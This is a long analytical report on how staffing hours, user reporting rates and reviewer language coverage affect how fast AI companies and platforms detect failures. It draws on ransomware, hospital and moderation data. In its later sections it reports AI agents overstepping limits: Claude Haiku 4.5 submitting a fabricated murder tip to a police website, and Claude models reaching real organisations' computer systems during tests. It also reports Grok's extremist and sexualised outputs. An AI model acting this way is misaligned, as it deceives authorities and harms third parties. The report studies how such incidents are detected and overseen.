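Weekends stand out much less than nights. The out-of-hours ransomware was spread almost evenly over the seven days, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays, so the gangs seem to prefer nights to weekends. A night may be long enough for them. Arctic Wolf (2025), which monitors security for about 10,000 organisations, described recent campaigns in which intruders gained wider access and encrypted unmonitored systems in under 90 minutes. An attacker who needs 90 minutes gains little more from a 62-hour gap than from a 14-hour one. Under the waiting-time arithmetic, a company should cover its weekends first. That holds for failures that arrive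 at random, but weeknights matter at least as much for defending against attackers.

There are other possible reasons for the pattern. Some gangs may be working office hours in another time zone. TechNadu's *After-Hours Cyber Threats Rise, Arctic Wolf 2025 Report Says* quotes James Maude of BeyondTrust, a security company, who said the timing was in many cases "a deliberate ploy" and not merely a time difference, but he offered no data. Selection also matters, because Sophos analysed cases serious enough to need its response teams, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. If staff stop more attacks at noon than at midnight, fewer daytime attacks reach encryption, and the daytime share shrinks even if attackers have no preference. This hardly weakens the case for paying for night cover, since attackers either choose hours when fewer staff are working or succeed more often during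 them.

The figures from Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) are harder to use. Of the respondents who had been targets of ransomware, 52% said the attack came on a weekend or holiday. Weekends and ten or so public holidays make up about 31% of the year, so this would imply a strong preference for days off, which is hard to reconcile with the even spread Sophos found. A year earlier, the figure in the same survey was 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Weekend Lull to Launch Ransomware Attacks*. A change in the survey seems a likelier explanation for the drop than a change in criminals' habits, since the 2024 edition covered 900 people in four countries and the 2025 edition covered 1,500 in ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Semperis and IAPP's *Thought for the week*. Semperis also relied on respondents' memory of the dates, whereas Sophos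 took its times from investigations.

Semperis found that, among organisations with a security operations centre, 78% cut its staff by half or more on weekends and holidays, and 6% left it empty. Asked why, 62% mentioned work-life balance, 47% said the organisation was closed at those times, and 29% hadn't expected an attack. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of such centres run around the clock, but that the most common size for a full team was two to ten people. On 40-hour weeks, ten people can fill 2.4 seats around the clock, and two people can fill less than half a seat. Many of the smaller centres that describe themselves as open at all hours must therefore be relying on on-call staff, contractors or software at night.

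Under a heading that constant vigilance is critical, Arctic Wolf reported that 51% of its alerts came outside business hours and 15% at weekends. These figures can easily mislead because they don't account for the number of hours in each period. If business hours are 50 hours a week, the other 70% of the week produced only 51% of the alerts, so an hour outside the working day had fewer than half as many as an hour within it. Weekend hours also had fewer than half as many as weekday hours. This is probably because alerts follow ordinary activity. Employees set them off by logging in from unusual places and installing things, mostly at work. TechNadu also reports that only 2% of more than 9,000 investigations turned out to be confirmed threats.

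Alerts therefore seem to fall at night while attacks rise. A night analyst probably has fewer alerts to read, but each is more likely to be a real attack. This is only a plausible guess, because it combines two companies' data on different customers, and both companies sell monitoring. If it also holds for AI products, a company that judged its night shift by the number of cases handled would underestimate the shift's value.

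All this applies more to deliberate misuse of AI products than to a model's own recurring faults, which aren't tied to particular hours. But when a fault arrives with a new version, the company chooses when it starts. OpenAI finished rolling out its flattering GPT-4o update on a Friday, so the first complaints came over a weekend. A company that releases changes on Tuesday mornings, and none in the week before Christmas, gets several staffed days to notice a problem, at little expense and without hiring anybody. This won't help with faults that take weeks to show.

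### The hospital weekend effect

Ransomware attacks show that attackers are drawn to hours when few staff are working. The best evidence on whether low staffing also makes accidental failures worse comes from medicine. Patients admitted to hospital at a weekend are more likely to die than patients admitted midweek, a pattern known as the weekend effect. Doctors have argued for more than twenty years about whether staffing is the cause.

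*Increased mortality associated with weekend hospital admission* (Freemantle, Ray and colleagues, 2015) analysed nearly 15 million admissions to English hospitals in 2013–14. Patients admitted on a Saturday were 10% more likely to die within 30 days than those admitted on a Wednesday, and patients admitted on a Sunday were 15% more likely. The increase was smaller for Friday and Monday admissions. About 11,000 more people a year died after being admitted between Friday and Monday than after being admitted on the other days.

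Freemantle and colleagues warned that it would be "rash and misleading" to assume that these deaths were avoidable. The UK government nevertheless listed the paper among the key research behind its plan for a seven-day health service with more senior doctors at weekends. Such services were estimated to cost more than £1 billion.

Weekend and weekday death rates are hard to compare because the patients differ. Half of Saturday's admissions and 65% of Sunday's were emergencies, compared with 29% on weekdays. Freemantle and colleagues adjusted for this and for age, diagnosis, earlier admissions and other illnesses. But hospital records of that kind show that a patient had pneumonia, not how severe it was on arrival. If people with mild pneumonia wait until Monday and people with severe pneumonia go in on Sunday, Sunday's admissions will have a higher death rate even if the care is equally good.

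Comparing hospitals is one way to test whether a shortage of specialists causes the extra weekend deaths. If it does, the excess should be largest where weekend staffing drops the most. Aldridge, Bion and colleagues (2016), in *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England*, asked senior doctors at 115 hospital trusts how long they had spent on emergency patients on a particular Sunday and Wednesday in June 2014. The typical trust provided only 48% as many specialist hours per emergency admission on the Sunday as on the Wednesday. Weekend patients were about 10% more likely to die, but trusts with a bigger drop in staffing did not have a bigger excess of deaths (the correlation was −0.04). Fewer than half the doctors replied, and a survey of two days is a crude measure of a year's staffing, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

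The same project then had 79 doctors assess the care itself by reviewing the records of 4,000 emergency patients at 20 trusts, half of whom were admitted at weekends (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020, *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*). The doctors found 0.405 errors per weekend patient and 0.411 per weekday patient. The error rate fell by about a fifth, on weekdays as well as weekends, between 2012–13 and 2016–17, a period in which the seven-day policy came in.

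Weekend and weekday patients differed before they reached the ward. More weekend patients came by emergency ambulance (52% against 42% on weekdays), fewer had a referral from a family doctor (8% against 20%), and more were already receiving or needed end-of-life care. Bion and colleagues suspect that part of the weekend effect begins outside the hospital, because family doctors and social care are harder to reach at weekends.

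Two of their results suggest otherwise. Trusts with a larger weekend drop in specialists also tended to have a larger drop in the quality of care, though the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Errors in resuscitation, the most urgent kind of care, were also 2.6 times as frequent at weekends. The reviews found only 38 such errors, and with nine categories of error, one may well stand out by chance. Still, if thin staffing does harm, one would expect to see it in resuscitation.

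Better measures of sickness shrink the effect further. Walker, Mason and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality risks associated with emergency admissions during weekends and public holidays*, added the results of 15 routine blood tests to the records of emergency patients at four Oxford hospitals. The results accounted for a third of the excess deaths among Saturday admissions, about half among Sunday admissions and 87% on public holidays. The remaining excess was concentrated among people admitted between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., when weekend staffing is unlikely to be at its lowest. Deaths were no more common when the hospitals were unusually full. However, the study had no direct data on staffing, and only 54% of admissions had a full set of tests.

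Sun, Girling and colleagues (2019) studied another large English hospital trust in *Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions*. The excess in weekend deaths effectively disappeared once they allowed for a score based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing. A US study of cancer patients with blood clots in the lungs, *Weekend admission and outcomes in cancer-associated pulmonary embolism*, had a similar result.

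Studies elsewhere have found different results. In Austria, *Weekends affect mortality risk and chance of discharge in critically ill patients* used a detailed severity score for patients at 119 intensive care units and still found 15% higher mortality for Saturday admissions and 11% for Sunday ones. *The Weekend Effect on In-Hospital Mortality*, a study of an internal medicine ward in Slovakia over 13 years, found the odds of death 31% higher at weekends after adjustment. Staffing might well matter more in some health systems than in others, and it may also matter which staff are missing. *Making sense of the evidence for the "weekend effect"* (2015), an editorial in the BMJ, cites research on stroke patients in which daily specialist rounds made no difference to weekend deaths, but the number of nurses on duty did seem to matter.

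Another argument against staffing as the cause is Freemantle and colleagues' finding that patients already in hospital don't die more often on Saturdays and Sundays, although the same reduced staff look after them. This is suggestive but not decisive, because a shortage of senior doctors could harm new arrivals without harming patients who already have a diagnosis and a plan.

Most of the weekend effect in England seems to come from sicker patients, with a small remainder still unexplained. AI companies that compare weekends with weekdays will meet the same problem. People who talk to a chatbot at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may be lonelier or in worse distress than those who use it at work. If on-call reviewers are woken only for serious cases, the cases handled at night will also look worse than the daytime ones, whatever the quality of the response. A company would need to compare cases of similar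 severity before attributing any difference to the rota.

The hospital evidence is a reason to doubt that a fifth reviewer on Sunday adds much, but it is little guide to the value of the first, and it does not show that night cover is unnecessary. The English trusts had about half their usual specialist time on Sundays, along with nurses, junior doctors and an open emergency department. Nobody has compared a staffed hospital with one that closes for the weekend. An AI company with no weekend staff is closer to the closed hospital, and the waiting times in the arithmetic come entirely from having nobody there.

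### Three failures of Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on X, so its failures are easier to date than most AI failures. Three of them began at night or around a holiday in 2025 and early 2026. A person on duty could have shortened the delay in responding more in some of these cases than in others.

xAI said that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. Users noticed, and newspapers covered it the same day. The company explained publicly the next day what had happened and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team to handle bad answers that the automated systems missed. It gave the time of the change but not the time at which staff noticed or reversed it, so outsiders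 can't tell how much of the delay was spent detecting the problem. xAI also promised to require a second person's approval for any change to the instructions, a rule that would have prevented the episode at any hour.

The July failure better supports the case for night cover. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI released an update that made Grok echo extremist posts by users, and the bot went on to praise Hitler. The company said it observed the problem on the morning of 8 July and that the update was active for 16 hours, or until about 3 p.m. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours, and the fault continued for another 3 to 9 hours after staff knew about it.

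Someone reading Grok's public replies overnight could have shortened the first part of the delay. Eight weeks earlier, xAI had promised a team to do this, so either the team wasn't yet working, or it missed the replies, or it saw them and couldn't act. Without an hourly count of the extremist replies, it is hard to say how much harm a night reader would have prevented, since many may have come only after users discovered during the day what the bot would say. The second part of the delay fell within ordinary working hours, so more night staff would not have shortened it. xAI could have released the update at 10 a.m. instead of 11 p.m. at no extra expense.

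The third case was mainly one of slow decision-making. Shortly before Christmas 2025, X gave users an easy way to have Grok edit pictures, and by New Year many were using it to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. The holidays may have slowed the company's understanding of the problem, but they can't explain the delay after Saturday 3 January, when Musk publicly warned users against making illegal content with Grok. X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers six days later, on Friday 9 January, and announced on Wednesday 14 January that it would block all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

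The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, or more than 11,000 an hour. At that rate, a reviewer on duty on New Year's Eve would have found examples within minutes, but that would have helped only if the reviewer could switch the feature off. Google instructs its on-call engineers to reduce the effect on users first and look for the cause afterwards, and they can do so at 3 a.m. without asking anyone. At X, the people who could switch the feature off already knew about the images and left it running for most of a week.

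## How much users report

Night staff can respond only to problems they know about. Grok's failures were visible to anyone on X, but most chatbot conversations are private. When a filter misses a harmful one, the company usually depends on the user to report it. The reporting rate is the share of affected people who report to the company, or the share of harmful events that are reported to it. Companies rarely know this rate, although it determines whether they get a first warning and how long they wait for it.

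### From a reporting rate to a delay

Suppose a fault affects n people and each reports it with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

If one affected person in a thousand reports, a fault that harms 100 people has about a 10% chance of producing a report. With 1,000 people the chance is 63%, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, if a share r of affected people report, a fault has to affect about 3/r people before the company can be fairly sure of receiving at least one report.

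If L harmful events occur per hour and users report a fraction r of them, the first report takes 1/(L r) hours to arrive on average, and the k-th takes k/(L r). At 200 harmful events an hour and a reporting rate of 0.1%, the first report takes five hours and the tenth takes 50. The later reports matter because one complaint rarely shows whether a fault is widespread, so the people doing triage may wait for several similar ones. In a language with a hundredth of the traffic, the first report takes 500 hours, or about three weeks, and the tenth takes nearly seven months.

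| Reporting rate | Average number of harmful events up to the first report | Average wait at 200 events an hour | Average wait at 2 events an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30 minutes | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 hours | 3 weeks |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 2 days | 7 months |

Individual cases vary a lot around these averages. If events arrive at random, there is a 5% chance that the first report will take more than three times as long as the average. At a rate of 0.1%, three times the average is 15 hours in the large language and nine weeks in the small one.

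The number of harmful events up to the first report is the same in both languages if their speakers report equally often, and higher in the smaller language if its speakers report less often. A fault in a small language is also more likely to go unreported, because it may affect fewer people in total. If 0.1% of harmful events are reported, a fault that harms 200 Amharic speakers before the next model replaces the faulty one has only an 18% chance of being reported.

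For the same reason, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. A month without a single report is compatible with about 3,000 harmful events if users report 0.1% of them, and with about 30,000 if they report 0.01%. A company can't tell from its reports which rate applies.

Reports of a serious fault are also mixed in with complaints about everything else. Suppose a product normally gets 1,200 complaints a day. A fault that adds one report every five hours raises the daily total by about five, while chance alone often moves it up or down by 35. Someone watching only the totals would need about seven months to be reasonably confident that complaints had risen, but someone reading the complaints might recognise the pattern after two days, at the tenth similar one.

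These formulas are accurate only if people decide independently whether to report and every fault has the same reporting rate. Neither condition holds in practice. Public mockery of GPT-4o's flattery probably encouraged other users to complain, and such bursts of complaints make a fault easier to detect. Differences in reporting rate between faults make detection less likely than the formulas suggest. Suppose users report one fault in ten at a rate of 1% and never report the other nine. The average rate is 0.1%, so the formula gives a 95% chance of a report once a fault has affected 3,000 people. The true chance for a randomly chosen fault is 10%, and it does not rise as more people are affected.

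### Measured reporting rates

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) provides one of the few measurements of how often chatbot users give feedback. It covers the logs of 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any answer, and did so for about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in about 2% of conversations.

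Those percentages include answers on which developers had no particular opinion. To find the answers that pleased or dissatisfied them, the researchers had a language model judge the tone of the developers' next messages. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, or roughly 2,900 turns in total. Even in these turns, where developers' annoyance or pleasure showed in their writing, they rated only 32 answers, or about one in 90.

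This is a rough figure, since the model's judgement matched human readers' in only 75% of the cases they checked. It also concerns the usefulness of an answer, which may be a poor guide to harm. A developer whose code doesn't work can ask again. Someone given dangerous medical advice has a much stronger reason to report it, but may not know it is dangerous.

Many people complain to the chatbot instead of the company. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' later messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations often contained negative feedback but rarely positive feedback. Companies store such messages, so they can search them for complaints that users never reported to them. Nam and colleagues found a usable signal in about 8% of turns this way, more than 13 times as many turns as had ratings. The method still works only when users are dissatisfied and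 the software can recognise dissatisfaction in their language.

Users' ratings may be more favourable than their written comments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found that about three-quarters of the ratings in samples from October and November 2024 were thumbs-up, but warns that the people who rate answers are a self-selected group. Among Google's developers, negative comments outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The comparison is loose because the products and users differ, but a company that monitors only ratings could easily think its users are happier than they are.

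Under-reporting is best measured in medicine. Researchers can find side effects through methods such as following patients or searching their records, and then check how many were reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

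These low rates come from systems that rely heavily on reports from doctors and other professionals, who have medical training and an official place to send them. A later review, *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon et al., 2023), found that common reasons for not reporting included a lack of time or interest and the belief that only serious reactions need to be reported.

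Chatbot users might report problems more often than doctors report side effects, because clicking a thumbs-down button takes a second, whereas a doctor has to suspect the drug and fill in a form. But they might report less often, because a doctor knows what a side effect is and a user may not recognize a chatbot's mistake. Even a reporting rate of 6% is high enough to reveal a common problem, since about 50 cases give a 95% chance of at least one report. At the 1% rate seen among Google's developers, the same chance would take about 300 cases.

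A company could measure its own reporting rate in much the same way as the drug researchers. People would read a random sample of conversations, count the harmful ones and check how many of them users had reported. The sample would need to be large, because harmful conversations are rare and reported ones are rarer. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful and users report 1% of those, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 harmful conversations and one report. Filters can reduce the reading by picking out likely cases, but then the estimate leaves out whatever the filters miss.

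### Hard-to-find forms and unanswered reports

The way companies design their products can affect how much users report. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask users for feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and AI features on shopping and social media sites. It found that the feedback controls were often hard to find, the wording was unclear, and the companies paid little attention to what users would get out of giving feedback. The study excluded products that had no feedback tool or were not available in English, so the market as a whole may well be worse.

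Frik and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay to design a better reporting tool, which they tested with 13 American buyers and sellers. Such a test is a reasonable way to find confusing buttons, but it can't show how many more reports of harm a better design would produce.

A rating also gives little information. A thumbs-down on a starvation diet could mean that the user thought the plan was dangerous or that they disliked the meals. Unless users can add an explanation, a reviewer with permission to read the conversation has to open it to find out.

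CCDH's test of OpenAI's reporting form, which got one reply to 20 reports, shows how much more effort a detailed report takes. Staff held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. The next day they reported the most harmful answers individually, choosing a category for each. OpenAI directs users to the form in an article about its compliance with EU law, where a distressed teenager is unlikely to look.

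The single reply offered no next steps and no way to discuss the report further. However, all 20 reports concerned just two conversations, so a sensible triage team might have treated them as one or two cases, which would make receiving only one reply less damning.

If staff read only one report in 20, the average wait until someone reads one is 20 times as long. In the example with 200 harmful events an hour, that wait would be 100 hours, although the first report would still arrive after five. The test can't establish what share of reports staff actually read. Users who never get an answer may also stop reporting, which would lower the reporting rate.

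### Who finds the failures that come to light

Another way to judge how much companies depend on reports is to check who found known failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this with Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. People detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, the figure Sidhu and colleagues took from this study, compared with only 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

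The 38.3% includes incidents found by Microsoft's own engineers, so the share reported by customers must be lower. Most incidents had little to do with harmful answers. Among the serious incidents the researchers studied in detail, about half involved slow or failing services and more than a third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. Users were often the ones who noticed bad output. A monitor that tracks response times and error rates will not detect a harmful answer delivered promptly.

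Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to immature monitoring. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 in the other services. About 11% of the monitors' alerts on AI services were false, compared with 6.6% of the incidents that people raised.

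Reports from people also took more work. When people detected an AI incident, Microsoft had to reassign it to a different team 14.3% of the time, compared with about 9% for incidents that monitors detected. Staff also resolved incidents from monitors faster, partly because automated alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide. A reporting form that collects the details engineers need could reduce this disadvantage.

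On average, AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to resolve as incidents in other services (1.12 against 0.65, scaled to conceal the actual times). AI incidents took longer even when a monitor had detected them, so reliance on human reports can't fully explain the difference. A single symptom, such as a strange answer, could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or misuse. Quick improvised fixes resolved 22% of serious AI incidents, compared with 55% of serious incidents in other services.

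All of this comes from one company, Microsoft, and the data end in early 2024. Its monitoring may have improved since. Many of its cloud customers are also businesses that lose money when a service stops, so they have far more reason to complain than someone using a chatbot at home.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found a much more extreme result in the AI Incident Database. They classified 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456.

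Companies may detect far more than 5% of their failures. The database collects public reports, and a company that quietly finds and fixes a fault has little reason to announce it. Suppose companies detect 500 of 1,000 incidents. If 5 of those become public, along with 95 of the 500 that companies missed, the database will contain 100 incidents and show a detection rate of 5%, although the true rate is 50%. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

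The researchers' choice of incidents probably lowered the figure further. They excluded malicious misuse, scams and impersonation, which companies' own investigators look for. Software then classified the remaining incidents, partly by keyword search, and the researchers have not yet compared its decisions with experts'.

In the same study, 87.5% of the incidents that internal monitoring had detected showed at least some evidence of the monitoring required by the EU's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But much of the difference follows from the definition, because the software used the method of detection as part of its evidence that monitoring existed.

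The 5% figure shows that outsiders report most of the failures the public hears about, and they notice failures in some countries and products far more than in others. Neither study can be used to calculate a reporting rate, because both start with failures that somebody found.

### Harms that users can't or won't report

Better report buttons and faster replies can get more users to report problems that they have noticed and want the company to fix. But users don't notice some of the most serious harms, or don't want the company to fix them.

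A pleased user has no reason to complain, and a user whose delusion the chatbot has confirmed may give it a thumbs-up. The company then receives a positive rating for the kind of conversation it most needs to review, and may use such ratings in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Users who are doing something wrong will not report a chatbot for helping them. Someone who asked for a convincing fraudulent email and got one has what they wanted, and reporting it would draw attention to them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* contains a slight hint of this. In both collections of conversations, user messages that led to positive feedback scored higher for toxic language than other messages did, perhaps because some users were pleased that the chatbot had gone along with an offensive request. But the difference was small, and offensive language is a poor measure of wrongdoing.

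A person in crisis may want help and still be unable to report a problem. Someone who is suicidal or psychotic may not see the chatbot's answer as a fault, or may lack the energy to fill in a form. Some of the people in the cases Hill and Valentino-DeVries found had died, so any report had to come from somebody else. Timing also matters more in a crisis, because a reply after seven days, like the one CCDH received, would be useless to a person in danger that night.

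Sometimes the victim is someone other than the user. When Grok undressed women in photographs, many of the images appeared publicly on X, so the women or people who knew them could see the images and complain. If a user makes such an image in a private conversation and doesn't share it, the woman may never know. If it circulates later, she may not be able to tell which product made it, and the company may have no record linking her complaint to the conversation.

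In these four situations the reporting rate is close to zero or the report comes too late, so even ten times as many users might not produce a useful warning. For the same reason, an automatic rollback that depends on complaints might work well when a model becomes rude or slow but fail completely when it becomes better at helping fraudsters. To catch those harms, a company needs filters, log reviews or outside help.

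### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI agents, which carry out tasks on websites and computer systems, can also cause trouble when no user is present. At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area at the time.

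Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published an account on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

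When Claude submitted a false tip, no user was talking to it who could have complained. The police might have noticed the tip, but it was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic had told them. The spam label kept the tip from wasting a detective's time, but it also removed the best chance that an outsider would report the error.

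The tip seems to have been a near miss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. A more believable message could have sent investigators looking for a witness who didn't exist, or given a family false hope.

The model sent the tip late on a Saturday night, but a weekend shift would have made no difference because staff had no signal to review. A rule against submitting forms on real websites might have prevented the tip, and an automatic alert for every submission could have brought it to someone's attention that weekend. The nine days between discovery and the call to the police are a separate problem, because people at Anthropic already knew about the tip by then.

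When nobody can report an incident, a company has to search its own records, and a search can easily miss one, as an earlier series of incidents shows. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day.

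Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, identified three incidents. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

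Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging but limited evidence that the search misses few such incidents, since one that caught only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time.

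Anthropic published that result on 9 September. It discovered the Philadelphia tip, a much less serious incident than the break-ins, 19 days later.

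## Which languages human reviewers can read

Someone usually has to read each case that reaches the company. If no reviewer on duty reads Polish, a case in Polish waits for one who does, or a reviewer judges it from a translation. AI companies publish little about which languages their reviewers read, so most of the evidence comes from social media platforms, which have to disclose this in the EU.

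### Why language multiplies the cost

Suppose a company gets 12 cases an hour, each takes 15 minutes on average, and four reviewers are on duty. This work fills 75% of their time. If every reviewer can take every case, a new case waits about 8 minutes on average. If the cases fall evenly into four languages and each reviewer reads only one, the average wait rises to 45 minutes.

The difference arises because cases arrive irregularly. In the shared queue, a case waits only if all four reviewers are busy, which happens 51% of the time. With separate queues, a Tamil case waits whenever the Tamil reviewer is busy, even if the other three are free.

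The figures come from standard queueing formulas, which assume that cases arrive at random and that handling times are exponentially distributed (many short cases and a few long ones). With one reviewer per language, the average wait is the share of time the reviewer is busy divided by the reviewer's spare capacity. Three cases arrive per hour in each language and its reviewer can handle four, so the average wait is 0.75/(4 − 3) hours, or 45 minutes. With a shared queue, the average wait is the probability that all four reviewers are busy divided by their combined spare capacity, which gives 0.51/(16 − 12) hours, or just under 8 minutes.

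To get the wait below 8 minutes with separate queues, the company would need a second reviewer for each language, bringing the total from four to eight. The wait would then drop to about two and a half minutes, but the reviewers would have nothing to read for more than 60% of their time.

Real caseloads are also uneven. If nine of the 12 cases are in English and the other three are each in a different language, the company needs at least three English reviewers and one for each other language. The reviewers for those three languages would be idle 75% of the time. Round-the-clock cover makes this worse, because the company would have to pay more than four people per language to cover a seat that gets one case an hour. Reviewers who read two languages reduce the idle time, since they can work on whichever queue is longer.

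### Moderators compared with content

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), by Tonneau and colleagues, measured how six social media companies divide their moderators between languages. The researchers averaged the moderator counts the companies reported under the EU's Digital Services Act from summer 2023 to autumn 2024, and treated any EU language a company left out as having no moderators.

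They then compared the counts with the amount of content in each language. For X they used 375 million tweets, and for YouTube a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its estimates using labels from native speakers.

About 16 million of X's EU users (14%) had no moderator for their national language. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users (16%) and 7 million Snapchat users (7%). These figures overstate how much content no moderator could read, because many people post in a second language. In the affected countries, an average of 31% of tweets were in the official languages that X didn't cover.

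Even languages that have moderators can have very few for their volume of posts. Relative to the number of posts, Portuguese had 9% as many moderators as English on X, and Arabic and Spanish had 7% each. The Media Leader reports that X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English, so Spanish had about two. Only German and Bulgarian had more moderators per post than English. Bulgarian had only one moderator, but its ratio was high because its users posted only about 92,000 times a day. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian for 78 times as many posts.

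YouTube, by contrast, had more moderators relative to content for most EU languages than for English. The main exceptions were Spanish and Portuguese, which both have large audiences in Latin America. The abstract of *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* reports that languages spoken mainly in the Global South averaged 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X.

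This comparison measures staffing relative to English, so it would not reveal whether a company staffed every language equally badly. Some differences may also be justified if one language has more harmful posts than another. The ratios are approximate because the tweets came from one day in September 2022, before most of the moderator counts. But only a very large error could explain the gap between English and Spanish on X.

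### The platforms' 2026 reports

In February 2026 the largest platforms published their first reports in a standard EU format, covering July to December 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compiled the moderator counts for eight social networks.

| Platform | Official EU languages covered, of 24 | Spanish | Portuguese | Italian | Polish | Danish | Maltese |
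|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (shared) | 23 | 2,961 | 1,923 | 433 | 126 | 25 | 1 |
| YouTube | 23 | 533 | 245 | 255 | 291 | 24 | 0 |
| TikTok | 22 | 336 | 93 | 234 | 50 | 11 | 0 |
| Snapchat | 13 | 80 | 35 | 51 | 49 | 56 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 12 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 9 | 36 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinterest | 8 | 22 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X still lists no moderators for 15 official languages, including Dutch, Polish, Romanian and Swedish. Zhong's *Twitter only has about a dozen people moderating half of Europe* reported 2,294 moderators in total in 2023, and X now has 1,059. In an earlier *DSA Transparency Report*, X described its review team as having "24-hour coverage", but one Italian speaker working 40 hours a week can be on duty for less than a quarter of that time.

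TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). By the second half of 2025 it reported 3,674. Social Media Today reports that it added 64 in the first half of 2026, leaving the total about 41% below the 2024 figure, although the reporting rules changed in between. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of Danish-speaking moderators fell from 27 to 11 at TikTok but rose from 15 to 56 at Snapchat.

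The counts need careful reading. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that companies had filled in the same form in different ways:

- Meta reported that all its moderators are proficient in English and that 4% work only in English. Its English entry of 308 appears to be that 4%, out of 7,704.
- Meta's Spanish and Portuguese moderators also handle content from outside the EU, so Portugal does not have 1,923 people to itself.
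- X listed more moderators who read English than it had moderators.
- YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do.

A moderator who reads three languages may also be counted three times, once for each language. The new rules set a minimum standard of B2, an upper-intermediate level on the European scale, which is enough to follow a news article but perhaps not teenage slang. The Danish centre adds that few reports show whether moderators work full time or a few hours a month, so a language with five moderators could have someone on duty most of the week or hardly ever.

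### Whether more readers would reduce harm

Staffing figures matter only if more reviewers would catch more harm. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. In the simulation, software ranked the tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting, and moderators read from the top of the list.

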